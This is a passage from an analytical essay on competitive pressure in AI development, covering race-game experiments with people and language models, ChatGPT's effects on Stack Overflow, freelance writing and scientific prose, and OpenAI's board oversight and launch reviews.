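*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the task. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

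Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 prize, far more than anyone earned in a single round. But the more often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For someone who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for risk would affect how safely they played. They found neither effect. They added the 10% group later, and it differed modestly from the other two.

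The finding in the title comes from an additional, unplanned analysis of 338 of the participants. The strongest predictor of a participant's choice was what the competitor had just done. Among participants who had last played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when they had just seen the competitor play unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). This is good evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, although it doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused theirs.

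The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had last chosen the safe option, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe one were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead (a coefficient of −0.296). This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe competitor, the estimate points the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. These results are too weak and mixed to conclude that falling behind drives unsafe development.

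The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. The unsafe option paid more in each round whatever the other player did, so some people would probably have chosen it even without a race. A better test would have included a group that faced the same risks and rewards without a competitor.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The human rate was 56%. Individual models also played much more uniformly than people did. Instructions saying that the company's executive liked or disliked risk changed a model's rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own taste for risk had made almost no difference.

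In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found that unsafe play didn't rise steadily as they added competitors. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results don't isolate the effect of more rivals on risk.

The models may not have been following the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report this check for the seven models they compared. The results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company executives, and they add little to what is known about how executives behave.

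### From games to companies

Games like these are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent. They show that firms can hurry without being reckless or mistaken about the danger, and that one firm's restraint may achieve little. Working through Qi's payoffs also shows that an objection to waiting periods that seems general depends on an assumption the paper never makes.

The results are sensitive to numbers that these models can't provide. In Qi's example, the first release comes at about 1.05 if the first firm gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, and at about 0.08 if it gets 90%. Nobody knew the real figure in November 2022, when OpenAI and Google both underestimated the public's interest. ChatGPT still had far more users than its competitors three years later, so going first was probably worth a great deal, but companies act on the advantage their leaders expect at the time.

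In Qi's game, development time is also the only way to improve a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to learn from its users, and a company that learns this way loses less by releasing early than the example implies. Some of that learning makes the product safer. A firm in the game releases only once, whereas Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations ten days after launch.

In these games, each firm is a single decision-maker that weighs the payoffs and picks a date. At Google in March 2023, people disagreed. Two reviewers wanted to block Bard, many employees agreed with them, and senior executives approved it as an experiment. They all faced the same rivals, so the outcome depended on who had the authority to decide as well as on the pressure to be first.

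## What a launch review would have to predict

To decide whether ChatGPT's wider effects justified stopping its launch in November 2022, a reviewer would have had to forecast how OpenAI's rivals would respond and how a free chatbot would affect people who wrote for a living or asked strangers for help online. OpenAI has published one attempt to forecast rivals' responses, but it concerned GPT-4 and appeared when the race was already under way.

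### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. Most of the card dealt with model hazard, such as help with planning attacks, but a section headed "Acceleration" dealt with other companies. In that section, OpenAI included racing, lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of powerful AI among the acceleration risks.

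To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their record in forecasting competitions. They predicted how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. This was a sensible design, because it is easier to compare two versions of a launch than to predict whether a launch will start a race. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

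OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's most likely effect on other countries would be greater demand for competing products. It listed conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and know-how shared among scientists. The conclusion about demand was reasonable but came late, since Baidu and Alibaba had confirmed in February that they were preparing chatbots.

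OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 instead of waiting another six months, until September. It had finished training the model the previous August, and it wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the release. It did not explain why it decided against six more. It may have thought that a delay would achieve little by then, since Google had announced Bard and an early form of GPT-4 was already running in Bing. OpenAI called its approach experimental, and outsiders can't check the forecasts because it did not list the indicators in the card or give the forecasters' probabilities.

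OpenAI was more forthcoming about publicity. It wrote that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet approach might do little to limit acceleration, especially when a product makes new abilities easy to access. It didn't name ChatGPT, but that launch fits the description best. OpenAI had released the chatbot so quietly that many of its own employees didn't notice. A company that limits its own announcements still can't stop a million people from trying a free product and posting the replies. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a promise of modest publicity when anyone will be able to use the product.

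*Decoding Intentions*, a paper on costly signals by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, assessed GPT-4's system card. CSET published the paper in October 2023, and Altman later held it against Toner. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received the card well. But the paper argued that the card was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's general commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it and prompted competitors to speed up or bypass their own reviews.

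They also presumed that OpenAI had not published such detailed testing for ChatGPT because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. If so, the company gave ChatGPT a lighter review because its model was familiar, even though the new chat page changed its rivals' conduct. If they are right, a launch's effects are also harder to forecast, because rivals respond to a company's whole record. Google's managers were unlikely to slow down because of a frank passage about racing from the company that had just alarmed them.

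The GPT-4 exercise is the only known case in which a developer asked forecasters how its own launch would affect the race. The nearest recent parallel is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model without releasing it to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release, and gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers caught up. Such a plan depends on a forecast of when rivals will have similar models. But Anthropic held the model back because of what it could do, rather than how its launch would affect the race, and a low-hazard product like ChatGPT would not have prompted the same decision.

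### A highest guess of 100,000

By March 2023 the forecasters knew how popular a chatbot could be, which nobody at OpenAI had known four months earlier. The Atlantic reported that before the launch, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI prepared its servers for that number, but more than a million people used ChatGPT within five days. Altman later admitted that he had expected about a tenth of the response.

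This error would have made any forecast about rivals unreliable. Google's managers were alarmed because ChatGPT was popular with the public. With only 100,000 users, it might have seemed like another demonstration, similar to Google's own AI Test Kitchen. Even a reviewer who understood Google perfectly would have predicted a calm response if they had accepted OpenAI's estimate of demand. Asking others in the industry would probably not have helped, since the public's enthusiasm surprised Google's executives too.

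There were some warning signs, however. ChatGPT was free and required no programming skill, so its launch would remove at once two barriers that had kept the public away from OpenAI's models. The best evidence was the popularity of DALL-E, which had taken more than a week to attract its three million users but showed that ordinary people would try generative AI in large numbers. There were also reasons to expect less interest. Early testers of the chatbot had not known what to talk to it about, and the staff who made the low guesses knew the product well.

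OpenAI had clearer signs about its rivals than about demand. People in the industry knew that Google was holding back LaMDA, and OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot too. If they believed Anthropic was nearly ready to launch, they had good reason to expect it to release its chatbot soon after ChatGPT.

A reviewer could have used this evidence without correctly predicting the number of users. Suppose the reviewer had given ChatGPT a 10% chance of reaching a million users in the first month, and Google a 70% chance of rushing out a chatbot if that happened and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a rush would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 12%. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a launch that will probably pass unnoticed can still carry a risk worth discussing. More than half of that 12% comes from the unlikely case of a hit, which OpenAI's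 staff left out of their bets.

A waiting list, like the one Microsoft used for Bing, would have let OpenAI measure demand before admitting everyone. It might not have calmed Google, though, because a waiting list of a million names would also have made news.

### Programmers who stopped asking in public

ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI, and the lack of warning gave economists a natural experiment. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) treats the launch as a shock from outside the labour market, because it came suddenly and its success was "largely unexpected". Few people had changed their plans in advance, so researchers can compare groups that chatbots affected strongly with groups they affected less, before and after 30 November 2022.

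The best-known example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly. Over the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to these sites, and by the end of that period it was down about 25%. The researchers considered 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia and China got access to ChatGPT anyway.

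*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* gives similar figures, with 14% fewer questions on average and 28% fewer by May 2023. But Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) pointed out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that an earlier version of that study had put the fall at only 2.6%. They argued that online communities diverge from one another all the time, and that researchers can easily mistake this for an effect of AI.

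To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the comparison for 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed. The pretend launches often produced "effects" as large as those in the published studies. Posting in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after the real launch, but these communities had already been shrinking at that rate, so the drop isn't clear evidence of an effect of ChatGPT.

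Posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. That limit is tight partly because the estimate was positive, since the design could reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran 274,411 posts through a program that detects AI-written text, to check whether AI-written posts had replaced those of people who left. They found too little extra AI text to hide even the smallest fall that others had reported for Reddit.

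Their criticism weakens the exact estimates for Stack Overflow but not the main finding. Questions on the site were already falling by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, but the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show a much faster fall afterwards.

| Year | New questions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
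| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

Ordinary change over time can't plausibly explain a collapse this large. Many newcomers found the site's moderators hostile, which may explain some of it, but the moderators had that reputation long before 2022. Newer and better coding tools also contributed heavily to the later falls, so ChatGPT's launch can be blamed only for the start of the collapse.

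Researchers disagree about which questions disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found that both beginners and experts posted less, and that votes on the remaining posts hardly changed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders?* reported that the drop was concentrated in the most common questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the site for three years after the launch and used an AI model to grade a sample of Python questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

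Programmers posted fewer hard questions as well as fewer easy ones, though the hard ones declined more slowly. If the shares that Han and colleagues found held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to fewer than 2,000 in December 2025. Their conclusion that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes is true only of each type's share of questions.

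The loss matters to people who never visited Stack Overflow. Anyone can read an answer posted there, and AI companies train their models on such answers, but a conversation with a chatbot stays with the company that runs it. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noted, this could add to OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI learns from its users while the public data its competitors need shrinks.

Testing the model alone would have shown that ChatGPT answered common programming questions fairly well, but it could not have shown whether people would stop asking one another. A reviewer could still have foreseen the direction of the change, because researchers had already described a "paradox of re-use", in which Google displays facts from Wikipedia and so gives people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

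The size of the effect was much harder to foresee. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors wrote that earlier lists of the risks of language models had overlooked the problem. Even after the launch, Stack Overflow expected only "some rises and falls" in its traffic and thought AI tools would lead to a surge of new questions. The company had reason to sound hopeful about its own future, but it also had better data than any reviewer. A reviewer who had predicted a general retreat from online advice would have been wrong about Reddit, at least for the first six months.

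### Freelance writers and their clients

Online freelancing is a good place to look for early effects on work, because clients hire people for short projects and can stop hiring at any time. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts for writing and coding, which AI could partly automate, with posts for work that needs manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automatable work had fallen by 21% relative to the others. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports separate declines of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

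*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divided freelance job posts into 116 groups by skill. Demand for skills that a chatbot could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20–50% below its expected trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Overall demand for freelancers still rose, because demand grew for skills that chatbots complemented or did not affect.

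A third study found a much smaller effect. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, and compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, as they explained in VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and its short-term effects on employment*. Exposed freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to the 2025 review. The effect may be smaller partly because the researchers counted jobs per freelancer rather than total jobs. When clients post fewer jobs and some writers leave the platform, those who stay share the remaining work, so jobs per writer fall less than the total. The same review cites evidence that the number of active writers and translators shrank, though more slowly than demand.

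The most recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork themselves. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as job posts in general between early 2023 and early 2025. Their baseline is the first half of 2023, so the figures leave out whatever writers had lost by then. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted a pattern of substitution, in which freelancers lost ground where people used ChatGPT heavily and gained it elsewhere. Both companies would like AI to be good for freelancers, but the decline in writing work doesn't flatter either of them.

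Clients gained part of what freelancers lost. In a 2023 experiment cited by Chin and colleagues, Noy and Zhang gave professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. A manager who can write a product description that quickly has less need to pay a freelancer for it. Even with an accurate forecast, a reviewer would have had to decide how to weigh a small saving for very many people against a large loss for a few.

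OpenAI could have run Noy and Zhang's experiment before the launch, because the benefit to each user doesn't depend on how many others use the product. The fall in demand for freelancers and the drop in activity on Stack Overflow appear only when thousands of people change their habits, so no trial with a few hundred people would have shown them. Tests before a launch are therefore likely to show a product's benefits to its users more easily than its harm to everyone else, and a reviewer who relied only on such tests would judge the product too favourably.

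A reviewer could still have predicted the harm to writers by reasoning from the model's abilities. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card that such models might displace workers. The effect on programmers was harder to predict. Demirci and her co-authors found that coding jobs declined, while *AI and Jobs* (2023), which studied another set of freelance records, found that software developers had benefited from higher productivity. If researchers with the data disagree about whether programmers gained or lost, a reviewer in November 2022 could hardly have known.

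### Chatbot prose in scientific abstracts

Language models use certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal", unusually often. Researchers use this pattern to estimate how many scientists write with AI. They extend each word's pre-2022 trend and treat any use above it as a sign of AI. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can observe how often scientists would have used these words after November 2022 without chatbots. Newer models may also use these words less, in which case the method would miss some of the text they produce.

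The estimates vary by field and rise quickly. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15% of abstracts in 2024 and 27% in 2025. For abstracts in Korean journals, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives 42% in 2025 and 72% in 2026, and finds that light polishing can't account for the change in vocabulary. Scientists are also using AI in the body of their papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that 20 words associated with AI writing more than doubled in frequency between 2015 and 2025, in both the abstracts and the main text of preprints.

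It is less clear whether this has done any harm. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex while sentences became simpler. The shift was strongest among authors who work in languages other than English. Lin and colleagues think AI helps these scientists publish in English, but that the new style may be harder for the public to read. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also found longer words and lower readability scores in more than 600,000 abstracts, but cautions that translation tools and changing conventions may have contributed. Harder words in an abstract matter little compared with a scientist's chance to publish, though neither study measured whether readers understood less or whether more scientists got published.

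Unlike the effects on Stack Overflow and freelancers, this one could partly have been predicted by testing the model. Testers could have had it write a few thousand abstracts and compared them with human ones to find the words it used unusually often. They could also have guessed that scientists would use it, though they couldn't have known how many. Even a reviewer who knew the number would have had no good reason to delay the chatbot because of this effect.

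### What a later launch would have changed

All these studies estimate the effects of chatbots becoming available. A reviewer deciding whether to postpone one launch needs to estimate the effects of the delay, which are usually smaller because the public would have got a chatbot from somebody a few months later anyway.

Suppose ChatGPT had launched four months later, and posting on Stack Overflow had then fallen by the same 25% and stayed there. The site would have kept a quarter of its posts for four more months, or about 260,000 posts at the rate of late 2022. By the same reasoning, a 30% fall in writing jobs that began four months later would have saved freelance writers a little over one month's worth of work. The delay would have prevented real losses, but they are far smaller than the totals people usually blame on ChatGPT.

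A delay would have been worth more if the people affected had used it to prepare. Han and colleagues mention that Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts shortly after ChatGPT came out. It did not reach an agreement with OpenAI over the use of its data until 2024. With a few months' notice, it could have written the ban in advance and negotiated while its users were still posting. Schools and journals could have drawn up rules on AI-written work. But OpenAI would have had to tell them that a chatbot was coming, and its leaders had chosen the date to launch before any rival.

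## Approval by the company's board

In 2022 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the non-profit's board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This makes the board an obvious candidate to run an *ecosystem-level launch review*, a decision before release that weighs a launch's effects on rivals and the public as well as the model's hazards.

### What the directors knew

Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition, which jurors watched on 6 May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, and his lawyers wanted to show that managers had hidden critical decisions from the board, according to Daily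 Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

Toner testified that she had learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had come to believe that Sam Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

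Two other former directors supported her. Shivon Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first complaint about Altman she had raised inside the company. In the fuller wording that Robertson and her colleagues recorded, the complaint was about not being told, not the chatbot's dangers or what Google might do. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) described this as concern about releasing ChatGPT, but the directors couldn't have objected beforehand because they didn't know about the chatbot. Zilis is a less independent witness than Toner, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

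Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, also testified about Altman's failure to tell the directors about the launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the directors could oversee the business only through information from its managers, and that they had little confidence in that information.

Altman has not denied that he failed to tell the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* includes his 2024 reply, in which he said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key preview and had not expected its success, but that he had "talked a lot with our board" about a release plan. He testified on 12 May 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

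The trial did not settle how candid he had been. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Still, both sides accept that the outside directors learned of ChatGPT after its release. (Altman and Greg Brockman sat on the board themselves, so part of it certainly knew.)

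### A small preview of an existing model

Altman's defenders say that the launch was too minor to take to the board. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for about eight months, and ChatGPT was a better-behaved version of it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, made this argument in The Economist. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* concluded that not telling the board would be serious only if it broke a rule or a clear expectation, and that nobody had made such a rule or expectation public. A board that approved every minor release would also be managing the company. Even an expert witness for Musk, the former law school dean David Schizer, testified that a non-profit's board oversees managers and does not manage the organisation itself.

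Altman's reply weakens this defence. He said he had discussed OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-4 with the board. If those talks were as full as he suggests, the directors had reason to think that the next large public step would come in 2023, with that model. In mid-November he changed course after hearing a rumour about a competitor, and he had two weeks to tell them, which a short email would have done. Even without a written rule, directors can reasonably expect to be told when a plan they have discussed changes.

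However, that email would probably not have stopped the launch, because a director who considered only the dangers of the model itself would have had little to object to. To raise the wider risk, someone would have had to ask why the launch date had moved and how Google would react.

A rule about wider effects would not have been enough on its own either. If OpenAI had required board approval for any launch likely to strongly affect rivals, Altman could have decided in good faith that the rule didn't apply, because he didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular. A better rule would depend on facts that managers can't easily misjudge, such as whether the product opens a model to the general public for free, or whether the company has brought the launch forward because of a competitor. ChatGPT met both conditions before anyone knew how popular it would be.

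OpenAI therefore had two gaps. Nobody was required to tell the directors about the launch, so they heard nothing. Even if they had heard, they would have had no particular reason to intervene, because no threshold covered more than the model. A duty to inform them would, on its own, have given them two weeks' notice, but they would most likely have approved the launch.

### Altman's dispute with Toner

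Toner criticised the launch for its effect on rivals' safety reviews only afterwards, in her October 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions*. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. He then approached other directors one by one about removing her. People with knowledge of the calls told The New York Times that he had said McCauley wanted Toner gone. When the other directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". Altman has said he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

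*An evaluation* judged the evidence inconclusive in 2024, partly because Toner was the only person who had made the accusation under her own name. McCauley has since testified, and TechCrunch reported that her testimony covered the false statement about her. Like Toner, she voted to dismiss Altman, so she is not a neutral witness. But she is best placed to know whether she wanted Toner removed, and Toner's version is now more likely.

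The dispute added to the directors' distrust of Altman, whom they dismissed on 17 November 2023, but Toner said they had already been seriously discussing his removal. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached these findings.

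Altman had a fair point that a director should normally raise criticism in the boardroom before publishing it. Toner couldn't have done that before the launch, because she didn't know about it. A board is also unlikely to discuss a launch's wider effects openly if a director risks her seat by arguing that it made rivals less careful.

### The joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft already shared a Deployment Safety Board when ChatGPT came out, but it was a safety committee, not a board of directors. In its 2023 policy statement, Microsoft wrote that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed review before its first release or before its use in a product. Staff then prepared documents for the committee on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks.

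A chat page for a model that developers had used since March would not obviously have crossed such a threshold. Microsoft also ran a second review of each finished product, which could catch problems caused by the page rather than the model. Microsoft still has a central process before release, which it describes as verifying that teams have addressed the risks. That is a sensible check for harmful replies, but neither review's description mentions how a launch affects competitors.

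The committee's record is poor even on model hazard, mainly because managers bypassed it or misreported its decisions. According to a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the test did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

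Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had excused a new model from the committee's review. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's. She then sent the model to the committee.

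Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. If this was the model Murati meant, her testimony contradicts that claim. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour for his work on the case, was asked to assume the claim was true. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That principle doesn't depend on which side was right about GPT-4 Turbo. Directors who rely on a safety committee need to hear its decisions from the committee itself, because a chief executive who wants to launch has a reason to report them favourably.

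### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI has since given a group of directors more explicit power. It formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board on the risks of powerful AI, according to Nover, in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change. The commitments allow the committee to require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's policy. They also require directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security.

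On paper, this committee could have stopped ChatGPT's launch. The older arrangement's weakness was that it had to wait for a model to cross a capability threshold, and this committee does not. A member could argue that a launch is a safety matter if it will lead Google to weaken its reviews. But the undertakings do not require the committee to consider rivals, and its ordinary work concerns OpenAI's own models.

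The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. In late 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the committee's power to do so affects the company's decisions or exists mainly in the documents.

Anthropic leaves more to its managers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors but does not approve products. Reviews of new models follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic expects to need as its models become more dangerous. In 2025, the policy required a fuller review if a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided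 whether the safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the Trust.

These policies do mention competitors, but mostly as a reason to relax a company's own requirements. OpenAI's framework for severe risks, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. Neither policy required the company to consider whether its own release might push another developer to release such a system.

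### Anthropic's two decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

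Anthropic's reason is an argument about ecosystem effects that covers what rivals would do if the company stopped, but not what they would do because it continued. The argument may still be correct. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one laboratory's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a rule for all three would. That is still a meaningful effect, though, and a company that wants to continue will find it easy to ignore.

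Two months later, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, even though it was the most capable model the company had developed, according to internal documents that the University of Maryland cites. Anthropic was in the same race in April as in February, so competition does not always decide the outcome. But this was an unusually favourable case for restraint. Testers could demonstrate the danger before release, and Anthropic would have taken much of the blame if criminals had used its model to attack hospitals or banks. Anthropic also kept some benefits of a launch, since important customers used the model and the public heard how capable it was.

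A company that delayed a harmless chatbot to avoid alarming Google would have none of these reasons. It could not demonstrate the harm in a test, few people would blame it for a rival's mistakes, and it would lose users to whoever launched first. Withholding a model also doesn't necessarily stop rivals from reacting. The published account of what Mythos Preview could do may have encouraged other developers to catch up, even though the public couldn't use the model.

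### Whether directors would say no

Board approval would still improve on what OpenAI did in 2022. A board can give the chief executive an order, which the two reviewers who wanted to block Google's Bard could not do. Outside directors don't work on the product or depend on its managers for promotion. Asking the board to approve ChatGPT would also have left a dated record of why OpenAI was in a hurry and how many users it expected. Instead, historians have to rely on anonymous sources and on what witnesses remembered in court more than three years later.

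However, the board's authority was weaker than it looked. When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares. Nearly all of its employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft worked to restore him. The board reversed its decision within days, and most of the directors who had voted against Altman left. The directors were partly to blame for this. Murati had complained about Altman herself, but she wanted him back and testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

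Halting one release is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, so the Safety and Security Committee may find its power easier to use. But a halt would still disappoint people with a lot of money at stake. KTVU reported that Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who had once challenged Musk for wanting to race towards powerful AI, testified that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. Employees with such holdings may care about safety and still dislike a delay that lets a rival get ahead.

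A more basic problem is that directors owe their duties to the company, which gains by launching first, while most of the harm falls on the customers of rivals that rush to catch up. The directors could learn everything about the launch, judge its effects correctly and still conclude that their company should go ahead.

OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to avoid this, because its duty was to a mission and not to shareholders. It could have weighed harm to Google's users when deciding on a launch. But the non-profit also owns a large part of the business, and by the time of the trial that stake was worth about $200 billion. OpenAI's lawyers cited this figure as evidence that the non-profit had done well. The stake also means that the non-profit has more money for its mission when OpenAI beats its competitors than when it holds back.

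In The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Hetzner quoted their reasoning that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one company, especially one whose directors had fallen out with the chief executive. But Anthropic had a different structure and no such quarrel, and its board still gave up the promise to pause alone because of what rivals might do. McCauley told the court in 2026 that OpenAI's failures were a reason for stronger government regulation, because it was "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive.

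## Approval by a regulator or another outside body

A regulator doesn't gain when one company launches before another, so it could weigh the harm a launch causes through its effect on rivals, which a company's directors have little reason to consider. Several governments now have rules on assessing or reporting risks around an AI release, though none bound OpenAI in November 2022. The table applies those rules, as they stand in December 2026, to ChatGPT's launch, which gave the public a new, free chat page for a model that developers had already used for months.

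| Rules | Trigger | Duty before release | Who can say no | Wider effects that count | Would they have caught ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks | No approval in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Society, but not rivals | Very probably not |
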